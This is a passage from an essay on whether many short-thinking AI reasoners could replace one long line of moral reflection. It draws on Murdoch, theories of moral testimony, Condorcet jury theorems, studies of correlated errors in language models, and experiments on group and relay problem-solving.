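The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch gives a smaller example in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). A mother thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar, and often noisy and childish. The mother always behaves correctly and lets none of this show. Murdoch supposes that the couple have emigrated, or that the wife has died, so that nothing more can pass between the two women.

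The mother then admits that she is old-fashioned, possibly a snob and certainly jealous, and tells herself, "Let me look again." Over time she comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous instead of undignified, and youthful instead of childish. The mother has behaved perfectly all along, so only her view of her daughter-in-law has changed.

The mother's question is roughly whether she has been fair. A coordinator might try to divide it by having one helper find out whether the young woman is noisy, another whether the mother is jealous, and another what good manners require. But the same laugh may be noisy to someone who dislikes the person laughing and cheerful to someone who doesn't. Measuring its volume won't settle which word is fair, and a helper has to know a good deal about both women to choose. The findings on jealousy then change the question about noise to whether the mother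 would have minded the same laugh from her own daughter.

The verdict, "You have been unfair to her," would fit in a line, but the mother might believe it and still see a noisy girl. She would lack what Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, calls moral understanding. *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) treats this as a set of abilities, which include following another person's explanation and judging new cases. If the mother had only taken a friend's word for the verdict, she would have to ask again when her other son brought home a loud girlfriend.

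Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Hills gives the case of Eleanor, who realises that eating meat raises moral questions, asks a reliable friend, and accepts on trust that it is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know this, but argues that Eleanor still has strong reasons to think the question through, because people need understanding to act well reliably, justify themselves to others and act for the right reasons.

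Karen Jones defends reliance on other people's moral judgement in *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge* (1999). She describes Peter, who wants to keep sexist applicants out of his housing co-operative but tends to miss the signs. He learns to trust the women who live there, and does better than he would alone. Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) adds that people often ask friends for moral advice and nobody thinks less of them for it. The jealous mother might do well to ask someone less involved.

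The dispute affects which parts of moral reflection people could hand over. If trusting a good source is enough, a vast inquiry could end in a short list of verdicts. On Hills's view, people would also have to work through at least some of the reasons themselves. Jones's case suggests that the answer varies. Peter needed to choose the right housemates that week, but he could learn to see sexism for himself later.

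Aristotle thought this kind of judgement takes time for everyone. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he observes that young people can be excellent mathematicians but don't seem to have practical wisdom, the ability to judge well what to do. He explains that practical wisdom concerns particular situations as well as general truths, and that people learn about particular situations through experience, which takes many years.

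Murdoch's example only partly supports him. After the couple leave, the mother has no further experience of her daughter-in-law, so her progress comes entirely from thinking, but that thinking draws on decades of dealing with other people. This suggests that an AI system might need both a long line of thought and a store of experience, and running it faster supplies only the thought. It could read millions of accounts of families and marriages, but whether reading can replace living through such things is an open question.

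The mother's thinking does seem serial, since each look starts from what the last one changed. But this is a story, and Murdoch decides how it ends. She acknowledges that someone might accuse the mother of deceiving herself out of kindness. Several people who knew the daughter-in-law could help settle that, ideally by answering separately, so breadth is useful for checking the result even in this case.

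Other people can also shorten the process. A friend might remind the mother that she had always found her own sister's bluntness charming, and she might see the point at once. Following an explanation is one of the abilities on Hills's list, and Aristotle advised people to listen to the old and experienced even when they offer no proof. Good teaching still takes several rounds, because a teacher picks the next example based on what the pupil just got wrong, but it is usually far quicker than working it out alone.

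AI reasoners forked from one that already had this kind of judgement might not need teaching, but the timing of the fork would matter a great deal. A thousand copies of the mother made before she doubted herself would agree that her daughter-in-law was vulgar. Copies made afterwards could each give fair attention to a different person, which is a good use of breadth. The mother would still have to take someone's word for what they saw or learn to see it herself. Murdoch also thought there was always more to see in another person, so the mother would never have a finished answer to report.

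| Question | Can helpers answer the parts without the whole? | Do the answers leave the other parts unchanged? | Do the answers fit in a short report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should a charity help hens or shrimp? | Yes, if they know which theory of welfare to assume | Mostly, though odd results side by side may reopen the method | Mostly, with one set of figures per theory and a note of shared assumptions |
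| Is a larger, worse-off population better? | Yes, each comparison seems answerable alone | No, the answers conflict and put one another in doubt | The verdicts do, but the reasons for giving one up do not |
| Has the mother been fair to her son's wife? | No, even choosing the right words takes a view of the whole | No, learning of her jealousy changes what to ask about the young woman | The verdict does, but the understanding does not |

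## Majority votes among many moral judges

Several people who knew the daughter-in-law could each form an opinion on whether the mother had become fairer to her, and then vote. A vote is the simplest way to use parallel breadth, because the judges can all think at the same time without reading one another's reasoning, and each reports a single word. In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet showed that, under certain conditions, a large enough group of mediocre judges is almost certain to be right. If moral questions met those conditions, a million short lines of thought might match a very long one while using almost no serial depth.

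### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose an odd number *n* of judges vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. If each judge is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

*P*(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* judges out of *n*. With five judges who are each right 60% of the time, the chance that exactly three are right is 34.6%, that four are right 25.9%, and that all five are right 7.8%. The majority is therefore right about 68% of the time. Condorcet's theorem says that if *p* is above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the panel grows and approaches certainty. If *p* is below one half, the majority gets steadily worse.

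| Each judge is right | 5 judges | 101 judges | 10,001 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 32% | 2% | almost never |
| 51% of the time | 52% | 58% | 98% |
| 60% of the time | 68% | 98% | almost always |

A proof sketched in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) shows why adding judges helps only if each is right more than half the time. Two more judges can change the verdict only if the first *n* decided it by a single vote. They then correct a wrong verdict if both are right, or overturn a correct one if both are wrong. The first event is *p*/(1 − *p*) times as likely as the second, so if each judge is right 60% of the time, a new pair is one and a half times as likely to correct the verdict as to make it wrong.

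Voting therefore amplifies the judges' tendency to be right or wrong, which may depend on how long each has thought. Suppose most people get a question wrong until they have thought about it for five years. If judges who stop after one year are right 40% of the time, a majority vote among a million of them will almost certainly be wrong. A single judge who thinks for five years and is right 60% of the time will do much better.

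The requirement is weaker when there are more than two options. Christian List and Robert Goodin proved in 2001 that the most popular answer is almost certain to be right in a large enough group if each judge is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. The right answer could win with only 30% of the votes if every wrong answer got fewer.

Unequal judges cause more trouble. On a panel with one judge who is right 90% of the time and four who are right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 79% of the time, so the best judge would do better alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the best rule for independent judges gives better judges more weight. Under that rule, the best judge on this panel would outvote the other four combined, and it would take six judges of their accuracy to overrule her. But the organisers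 have to know which judges are better, and in ethics people often disagree about that too.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

Judges who never meet can still make the same mistakes. If a witness lies convincingly, most of the jurors may believe him, even if they vote by secret ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such influences common causes, which include shared evidence, shared concepts, and noise or heat in the courtroom.

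One way to model this is to let *V* be the share of all possible judges who would answer a given question correctly, which might be 0.9 for an easy question and 0.2 for a misleading one. If *V* follows a beta distribution, whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β, then the number of correct votes follows a beta-binomial distribution. A typical judge is right with probability α/(α + β), and the correlation between two judges is 1/(α + β + 1).

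If judges are right 60% of the time and have a correlation of 0.2, then α = 2.4 and β = 1.6. A majority of five such judges is right about 64% of the time, compared with 68% for five independent judges. An unlimited panel always returns the answer that most possible judges favour, so it is right whenever *V* is above one half. That happens on about 67% of questions, and adding judges to a smaller panel cannot raise its accuracy above that level. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) proves that an unlimited panel in this model always beats a single judge who is right more than half the time, though the panel need not reach certainty.

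A formula from survey statistics expresses the loss from correlation as an effective number of votes, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between judges. When ρ is 0.2, this number never exceeds five, and a panel of unlimited size does perform about as well as five independent judges.

Ladha (1992), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, proved that a majority vote is still more accurate than the average judge if the votes are not too strongly correlated. His guarantee is cautious because it covers every pattern of dependence. For a very large panel of judges who are right 60% of the time, it requires an average correlation below about 0.03. In a different model, Kaniovski (2008) found that adding judges with positively correlated votes can make a jury less accurate up to a certain size and more accurate beyond it.

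In the handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that Condorcet's two conditions, that the judges are independent and that each is right more than half the time, are in tension. The judges are independent only if we hold fixed everything that influences all of them, including the evidence. But in cases where that evidence is misleading, most judges are wrong, and the second condition fails.

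Their theorem requires only that judges beat chance by a given margin more often than they fall short of it by the same margin. Suppose that the arguments everyone has read are helpful on 80% of moral questions, and each judge is right 70% of the time on those. On the other 20%, the arguments are misleading, and each judge is right only 30% of the time.

| Shared arguments | One judge | 5 judges | 101 judges |
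|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful (80% of questions) | 70% | 84% | almost 100% |
| Misleading (20% of questions) | 30% | 16% | almost 0% |
| All questions | 62% | 70% | 80% |

A larger panel corrects the mistakes individuals make in weighing the arguments, but it can't be more accurate than those arguments allow. To get beyond 80%, somebody has to find a new argument, which might take one long line of thought or many people looking in different places.

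Dietrich and Spiekermann allow one possible exception, if each judge gathers new evidence, as when different doctors run separate tests on the same patient. In ethics, the closest equivalent may be experience. A prisoner and a guard each know things about punishment that the other doesn't, but copies of one AI system start with the same knowledge.

### How alike AI models' mistakes are

Models from different companies might be more independent than copies of one model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two public leaderboards. On the first, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the three wrong options. On the second, which covered 349 models, they matched 42% of the time,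 compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Accurate models often agree because both are right, so measures of their similarity have to correct for that agreement. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they match on 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity score is 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement. It found that, across 130 models, mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, and that harder questions explained little of the trend.

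*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors affect a vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, about twice the figure in the example above, so the nine models provided only about 2.2 effective votes. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for independent judges in Kohli's simulation. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges.

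In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so a reasoner who could recognise a correct answer on seeing it could have reached that score by choosing among the fifteen models' answers.

None of these tests concerned ethics. Models trained on similar books and websites may well share moral mistakes too, but nobody can measure that in the same way without a list of correct moral answers. Even with a list, an apparent shared error may be a mistake in the list. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 questions on a test of more than 12,000, and some of their agreement came from flaws in the test. If every model rejected a moral view that most people hold, observers could interpret this as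 a shared bias or a moral discovery.

How much trust a vote deserves also depends on how correlated the judges are. If independent judges are each right 70% of the time, only the margin matters, so the majority is 84% likely to be right whether the vote is 8–6 or 2–0. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that large panels almost always look divided, even when the majority is very reliable. A million independent reasoners who are each right 60% of the time would split about 600,000 to 400,000, and the majority would almost certainly be right, but people who saw 400,000 dissenters might not believe it.

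Unanimity can make people overconfident. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 items and were right on 91% of them, while nine independent judges would have been right on more than 99.9%.

### Whether diversity beats ability

If shared mistakes are the problem, organisers could choose judges for their differences instead of their accuracy. The best-known support for this idea is a 2004 simulation by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. Solvers searched for a high value on a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value. Each solver used three numbers between 1 and 12. A solver with the numbers 3, 7 and 1 looked three places ahead and moved there if the value was higher, then tried seven places and one place, and stopped when none of the three was an improvement.

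There are 1,320 such solvers. Hong and Page compared a team of the ten that did best alone with a team of ten chosen at random. On average the random team found higher values, because the best solvers used similar numbers and got stuck in the same places.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson replied in 2014 that the theorem Hong and Page published with the simulation assumes most of its conclusion. One of its conditions is that wherever one solver gets stuck, some other solver can make progress, so a team that is large and varied enough is almost certain to succeed. In 2019 Patrick Grim and colleagues repeated the simulation on less random rings, where a method that works in one place is more likely to work in another. They found the result was fragile and teams of the best solvers could outperform varied ones.

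Solvers in Hong and Page's teams worked in sequence and did not vote. Each started where the last had got stuck, and variety helped by letting the team make more successive improvements. This result gives some support for having different kinds of reasoners improve a moral argument in turn, but little for polling them. It also depends on solvers agreeing about which positions are better, and people comparing two revisions of a moral principle often disagree.

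### Whether moral votes have a truth to track

Jury theorems apply only to questions that have a correct answer before anyone votes, and some philosophers deny that moral questions do. The encyclopedia entry argues that this requirement is weaker than it sounds, because moral truth need not be independent of human thought. If a society's earlier agreements determine what is right there, a panel can still be right or wrong about those agreements. If the right answer is whatever humanity would conclude after a long reflection, a panel of judges who each think briefly could try to predict it, but only if every such reflection would reach the same conclusion.

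Even if a truth exists, we may not know whether the judges are right more than half the time. We can't determine this from the votes alone, because two independent judges who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of two-option questions, and so do two judges who are each right 20% of the time. The historical evidence is mixed. People have abandoned many moral mistakes, but a vote among free citizens in Aristotle's Athens would presumably have approved of slavery.

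The philosopher David Estlund points out that the way a question is put also affects accuracy. Suppose there are twenty moral theories, one of which is true, and judges vote yes or no on each. Any particular theory is unlikely to be true, so sensible judges might reject all twenty. They would be right about nineteen of the theories but wrong about the true one.

Estlund considers Condorcet's theorem "too shaky a basis" for democracy and defends it on other grounds. He accepts that some people judge better than others but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those excluded from power could rightly object. The same argument would count against giving authority to a panel of AI reasoners, however accurate, if the people it governed could reasonably doubt its judgement.

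Other epistemic democrats, who defend democracy partly because they think it makes good decisions, rely more on voting. Hélène Landemore argues that majority rule complements open discussion, with discussion producing the options and the vote picking the best. Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann put jury theorems at the centre of *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018). Dietrich and Spiekermann give up the claim that huge groups are infallible, but they think larger groups are still more reliable under realistic assumptions.

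That defence works best when the larger group's members are about as good as the smaller group's, which may not be true of short and long thinkers. If a short thinker is right 55% of the time and a long thinker 90%, it would take about 160 independent short thinkers to match one long thinker. If the short thinkers' votes had a correlation of 0.2, as in the earlier example, no number of short thinkers would be enough to match the long one.

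### Votes on linked questions

Moral conclusions usually depend on several premises, and a panel that votes separately on the premises and the conclusion can reach inconsistent answers. Suppose three judges agree that eating octopus is wrong if and only if octopuses feel pain and their pain outweighs a diner's pleasure.

| | Octopuses feel pain | Such pain would outweigh the pleasure | Eating octopus is wrong |
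|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when each judge is consistent, a majority can accept both premises of an argument and reject the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule can guarantee complete and consistent answers if it lets each judge hold any consistent set of opinions, counts all judges equally, and settles every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

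A panel can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the premises and deducing the conclusion, or by voting only on the conclusion. The two procedures can give different verdicts, as they do here, and neither is always more accurate. Suppose each judge independently has a 70% chance of being right about each premise.

| What is true | One judge's conclusion | 5 judges vote on the conclusion | 5 judges vote on the premises |
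|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises | 49% right | 48% right | 70% right |
| Only one premise | 79% right | 93% right | 86% right |
| Neither premise | 91% right | 99% right | 97% right |

When both premises are true, a judge has to get both right to reach the correct conclusion, and will do so slightly less than half the time. With 101 judges, a vote on the conclusion would be right only about 42% of the time, while votes on the premises would almost always be right. Longer arguments widen the difference. If an argument has ten true premises and a judge is right about each one 90% of the time, the judge will accept all ten only 35% of the time.

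Splitting an argument into premises therefore works well with many parallel judges when they can judge each premise separately. But someone seeking reflective equilibrium often judges a premise partly by what follows from it, and people may be surer that the surgeon must not kill his visitor than of any principle that explains why. If so, a vote on the conclusion would be more reliable, though it would leave the panel without an agreed reason for its verdict, which is a serious loss for anyone who wants moral understanding.

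### Merging models' moral scores

*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines models' moral judgements without assuming that there is a truth to find. Several models scored 42,501 personal dilemmas posted on Reddit, rating how acceptable each one was from 0 to 1 under five approaches to ethics, including utilitarianism and deontology, which judges acts by duties.

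Yuan and colleagues weight each model by its estimated reliability instead of counting every model equally, and they estimate reliability without an answer key. They begin by guessing how each model tends to score acceptable and unacceptable cases, and from this calculate the probability that each case is acceptable. They then use these probabilities to improve the guesses, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing much. A model has more influence if it scores the two kinds of case very differently and fairly consistently. In a group of four models, GPT-4o mini averaged 0.66 for acceptable cases and 0.42 for unacceptable ones, while Llama 2 13B averaged 0.53 and 0.40 and so had less influence.

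A test of the method included a fake model that scored every case 0 or 1 at random. Under simple averaging, the fake model was closest to the consensus, but the method gave it very little influence.

This method treats a model as reliable if its scores fit the pattern in the others' scores. If four models shared a prejudice and a fifth did not, the fifth would look unreliable. Yuan and colleagues also retrained Llama 2 13B, the model that agreed least with the others. They adjusted how it represents the words for deontology and utilitarianism, and its agreement with the group on deontology rose from 38 to 59 out of 100. Their aim was coherence, because they think such dilemmas rarely have an objectively correct answer. But if the goal is to find the correct answer, retraining the model that disagrees removes the independence that makes voting useful.

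The method also needs some initial agreement among the models. When Yuan and colleagues tried it on four versions of Llama, the scores were so uncertain and inconsistent that no clear consensus emerged, and retraining the weakest model reduced its agreement with the others.

### Choosing reasoners by their record

*Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post by Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, describes a proposal by Carl Shulman, who writes about advanced AI, for finding out which reasoners to trust on questions that nobody can check. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason differently. Some would put more weight on intuition, others on simplicity, and they might disagree about whether to trust judgements about cases more than general principles. The developers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, science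 and forecasting, then put the moral questions to those that did best.

This would replace the guess that *p* is above one half with a measurement, but only of accuracy in other subjects. Bentham's Bulldog admits that good reasoning in science might consist mostly of finding simple theories that fit the data, and that ethics might also require the right starting intuitions. Two systems could give identical answers to every question in physics but disagree about whether an animal's pain matters as much as a person's, and their records in physics would not help anyone choose between them. Aristotle's remark that young people can be excellent mathematicians without practical wisdom suggests that people, too, can be good at one kind of reasoning without being good at the other.

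Bentham's Bulldog replies that superintelligent systems would at least avoid common biases, such as our tendency to ignore the size of a problem because we can't picture it. This seems a good reason to expect some improvement. A system that had learned to take numbers seriously in forecasting would probably also do so when comparing 1,000 hens with 20,000 shrimp, though it would still need a view about how much a shrimp matters.

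The post also suggests mixing the views of the best systems and trusting them where they converge. But Kim et al. and Goel et al. both found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. If that remains true, the most accurate systems would also be the most likely to be wrong together, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed. Developers could reduce this problem by including a few systems that reason very differently, even if they scored slightly lower.

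A more direct test would use moral questions on which opinion has now settled. For instance, developers could train systems only on texts written before 1700 and see which of them came to reject slavery. This would assume that later opinion was right and test the systems only on mistakes that people have already noticed.

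## Experiments with people who each hold part of a problem

When a group divides a question into parts, its members have to take over one another's unfinished work, which voters never do because a vote combines finished answers. Researchers have run a few experiments on how well people take over unfinished work, none of them about ethics.

### Ten minutes each

In late 2018 Ben Goldhaber, working with Ought, ran a simple test of the factored cognition hypothesis with programmers. Each had ten minutes to work on a problem before handing it to someone new, who received a shared document of notes and the code written so far. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. In one, the solver must count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The organisers expected a participant working alone to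 need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, 25 of which got a chain of more than five people. They solved four problems in 48 total hours of work. At the slowest solo pace the organisers estimated, one person could have solved 32 in that time. That comparison is unfair to the relay, because the work was spread thinly and many chains stopped early. The organisers never timed people working alone on the same problems, and they concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient. Wentworth has described the experiment as a clearer failure, but his account is second-hand.

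Players spent much of their time catching up. One remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read the problem and what others had tried. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem and made real progress. But one line of their program handled the first digit of each number wrongly. Each player had only ten minutes and had to understand the program before questioning any line of it, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished.

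Players did best when they inherited a self-contained next step. One problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a newcomer could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Such a step is a good interface in Wentworth's sense. Players also began marking which notes to skip, and some spent their whole turn tidying up for the next person.

A relay has no parallel breadth, since only one person works at a time. It isolates what is lost when one person hands a line of thought to another, which matters to any plan for reaching great serial depth with thinkers who each work only briefly. AI systems read much faster than people and would lose less time at each handover, though they might still inherit a mistake and build on it. The 41 programmers at least knew that they had not succeeded, because Project Euler checks answers automatically. A chain of moral reasoners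 with a similar mistake near the start might finish without ever discovering it.

### Judges who see one step

In Ought's first experiments, people split a task into a tree of smaller pieces, did the pieces and put the results together. Any interesting task needed an enormous tree, so in March 2019 Ought switched to splitting up the checking of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) argues that checking is often easier than solving, as with a Sudoku, and that people who can already answer a hard question shouldn't have to rebuild their skill piece by piece.

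In the new design, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album, but could read only 650 characters, or about a hundred words. Two experts who had read the whole review proposed different answers. One was honest and the other was trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and since the experts could disagree about those too, each question went to another judge with the same limit. The experts could lie about anything except the exact words of the review.

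Ought had not shown that judges reliably picked the honest answer. One tree was still unfinished after more than two months, though 22 people had worked on 195 assignments covering 42 sub-questions. To keep trees small, Ought had the two experts agree on one branch to explore and concede the rest, much as in AI debate. It had also hoped that players would discover good ways to question the experts as they went along, but they found tactics that suited album reviews. Ought concluded that a few people would need to spend concentrated time working out how to divide the thinking.

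Ought (2020) reports a simpler experiment. Ought staff read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about each that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." They supported each claim with a few sub-claims, and each sub-claim with short quotations. Another staff member added quotations that counted against the argument. Each judge saw one step, either a sub-claim with its quotations or the main claim with its sub-claims, and estimated how likely the conclusion was. If any step seemed too weak, the whole claim counted as false.

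Ought analysed arguments for 24 true claims and 25 false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the most favourable settings, judges who evaluated the arguments step by step accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones, so they were right about 69% of the claims. Rejecting every claim would have been right for 51%.

Ought chose those extreme settings after seeing the results. A step passed only if nearly every judge gave it a probability of at least 23%. Under a more ordinary rule, fewer than 60% of the verdicts were right. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they rated even false claims as more likely true than false.

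As with the ten-premise argument, such disagreement does more damage when there are more steps. Having several judges vote on each step would help if their mistakes were not too similar.

No vote would correct some mistakes, because the evidence needed to correct them did not fit into one step. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The full review made clear that they were older and that one was a college graduate, but these facts were too scattered for the opponent to fit into a 200-character quotation.

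True claims sometimes failed for the same reason. One reviewer wrote a paragraph about the small cruelties that a woman called Ruth suffers before she snaps. The paragraph makes clear that he liked the film, though no single sentence conveys much. The mother's view of her daughter-in-law also rested on many small impressions that meant little individually.

This experiment isolated the effect of seeing a single step and also compared arguments of different lengths. Accuracy was 65% for arguments with one layer of quotations and 69% for those that also had sub-claims, a difference too small to show that the extra layer helped. Ought's staff had written the claims to suit the longer arguments, which should, if anything, have favoured those arguments. Ought stopped these experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to building a tool for forecasters.

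### Groups that see the whole problem

In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited readers of his blog to help him prove a theorem in public. He hoped they could prove it without any one person having to think very hard. The theorem concerns a kind of noughts and crosses on a board with many dimensions, three squares wide in each. It states that if the board has enough dimensions, anyone who fills a fixed share of its squares, however small, must complete a line. Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved this in 1991 with advanced methods, and Gowers wanted an elementary proof.

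Gowers and Michael Nielsen later reported that 27 people wrote about 800 comments in 37 days, by which time Gowers was confident that they had a proof. This became known as the Polymath project. Unlike in Ought's experiments, the participants chose to take part, many were professional mathematicians, and all could read everything. The comments came to about 170,000 words, so a latecomer reading at 250 words a minute would have needed over eleven hours to catch up, compared with ten minutes for a relay player. Polymath had no comparison group either, so nobody knows whether Gowers would have found the proof alone in the same time. Some later Polymath projects ended without a solution.

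One of the more successful later Polymath projects followed Yitang Zhang's 2013 proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. Zhang had worked on it alone for years. Polymath participants refined his methods and cut the bound to 4,680. James Maynard, also working alone, then found a better method, as Terence Tao did at about the same time, and the group used it to reach 246. In this case individuals supplied the new ideas and the group was very good at improving them, partly because everyone could easily tell whether a new result was better.

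*Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled study of groups that can talk freely. In it, groups of four chatted online to estimate unfamiliar quantities. A group guessing the height of the Eiffel Tower might average its members' first guesses, or it might compare the tower to a 100-storey building with 3.5-metre floors and get 350 metres, which is close to the true height.

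Of 60 groups, half were told to split the question into parts like this, and half to share and combine their first guesses. The groups that split the question made slightly smaller errors, a difference that was only just statistically significant. In another experiment, 80 people working in groups and 80 working alone all used the splitting method, and those in groups ended with more accurate individual answers. The people in groups also used more phrases such as "too much" and "too little", which suggests that they were correcting one another's assumptions.

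Together, the two experiments compare splitting a question with pooling guesses, and splitting it in a group with splitting it alone. Neither tests splitting a question among people who can't see all of it. A group member who thought 100 storeys was too many could say so at once, whereas one of Ought's judges could catch a bad assumption only if it was in the step on the screen.

### Chains against separate solvers

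*Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains as Methods for Collective Problem-Solving* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) is probably the closest test with people of whether breadth can replace depth. Its 48 participants saw ten light bulbs, each on or off. Each of the 1,024 possible settings had a score, with a maximum of 1,000. A player could switch one bulb per turn, see the new score, and switch the bulb back if the score was worse. Each player controlled only three of the bulbs in some games and six in others, with two turns for each bulb they controlled.

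The players worked in groups of eight. In one arrangement, the chain, each player began from the setting where the previous one had stopped, and the group's result was the last player's setting. In the other, all eight began from the same setting and worked separately, and the group's result was the best setting any of them reached. Both arrangements used the same total work, but the chain had eight times the serial depth.

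Neither chains nor separate solvers were always better. In the easier version, the effect of each bulb depended on only one other, so a series of small improvements usually led towards the best setting. Chains won there by about 140 to 260 points, because each new player could improve bulbs that earlier players could not reach. In the harder version, each bulb's effect depended on eight others, and small improvements often led to a dead end. Separate solvers won by about 50 to 150 points, because a chain inherits its predecessors' dead end, while eight separate attempts get stuck in different places. Chains could also lose good solutions. When a switch lowered the score, players failed to reverse it at once about 11% of the time, and nobody came after the last player to correct the mistake.

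Dense connections favoured separate solvers here, whereas in the argument from holism, dense connections between moral beliefs seemed to favour a single long line of thought. But each solver attempted the same problem rather than taking a part of it, and the experimenters could keep the best attempt because every setting had a score. A million attempts at a moral theory would be much less useful if nobody could tell which was best. Yahosseini and Moussaïd also ran simulations in which the searchers got less guidance from the score, and the chains did better in those. If that result carries over to people, it favours depth in ethics, where there is no score.

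### How often to compare notes

Most real groups fall between a chain and a set of strangers, because their members work apart for a while and then talk. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer studied how often they should talk in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (2018). They put people in groups of three and asked each person to find the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map. Everyone had 17 attempts of 50 seconds at each map. Some could see the other two players' latest routes every time, some only every third time, and some never.

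| Contact with the other two | Groups that found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Groups that found it when players could reload their best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third attempt | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Players in constant contact copied one another and tried fewer routes. Players with no contact explored more, but their average route was longer. Groups with occasional contact found the shortest route about as often as groups with none (48.3% against 44.1%, a gap that could be chance). Their average route was as good as that of groups in constant contact. Even the player in the lead gained from seeing the others' worse routes, apparently by borrowing good stretches from them.

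In a second set of trials, shown in the last column, players could reload their own best route with one click. They explored less, and the advantage of occasional contact disappeared. A reasoner who keeps returning to an early theory may lose as much variety as one who keeps looking at what others think.

If moral inquiry works the same way, AI copies should reflect separately for long stretches and then exchange arguments, instead of sharing every thought. But a player could take five cities from someone else's route and see at once whether the trip got shorter, and moral arguments may not allow such a quick check. Bernstein and colleagues also do not expect the benefit on problems where similar solutions can differ greatly in quality. A moral theory may be like that if altering one principle changes its verdict on many cases.

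### From puzzles to moral questions

Supporters of HCH expect its power to come from enormous size, so they can dismiss the failure of small trees. Ought's arguments averaged about four steps, while the tree in the earlier example has over a million thinkers. Ought had trouble finishing a tree of 42 sub-questions, which suggests that experiments with people will never come near that size. Most relay players also worked on only a few problems, whereas colleagues who have worked together for years know what to write down for one another. A trained team might do much better, and so might AI systems that had practised dividing problems.

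The controlled experiments all had a right answer to compare with. Ought's judges, for example, were counted as right if they agreed with someone who had read the whole review. Questions about the ownership of digital minds have no such answer to compare with. Researchers could still give some people a long moral argument to study in full, give others one step each, and compare the verdicts. That would be new, since people in studies of group discussion about moral dilemmas usually hear the whole case. It would measure how much dividing an argument changes people's conclusions, though the people who read the whole argument might also be wrong.

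## Breaks, sleep and elapsed time in human insight

The people in those experiments worked on their puzzles almost without pause. In ordinary life, someone who gets stuck often puts the problem aside, and the answer sometimes comes to them days later. A break adds elapsed time but no work. If breaks still improve thinking, a million AI copies that each think for an hour would miss a benefit that one person gets from working on a problem over a month of evenings and weekends.

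### What a break is worth

Psychologists call improvement on a problem after a break from it incubation. In a typical experiment, everyone works on a problem for a few minutes, then some people carry on while others do something else before returning to it. Both groups spend the same total time on the problem.

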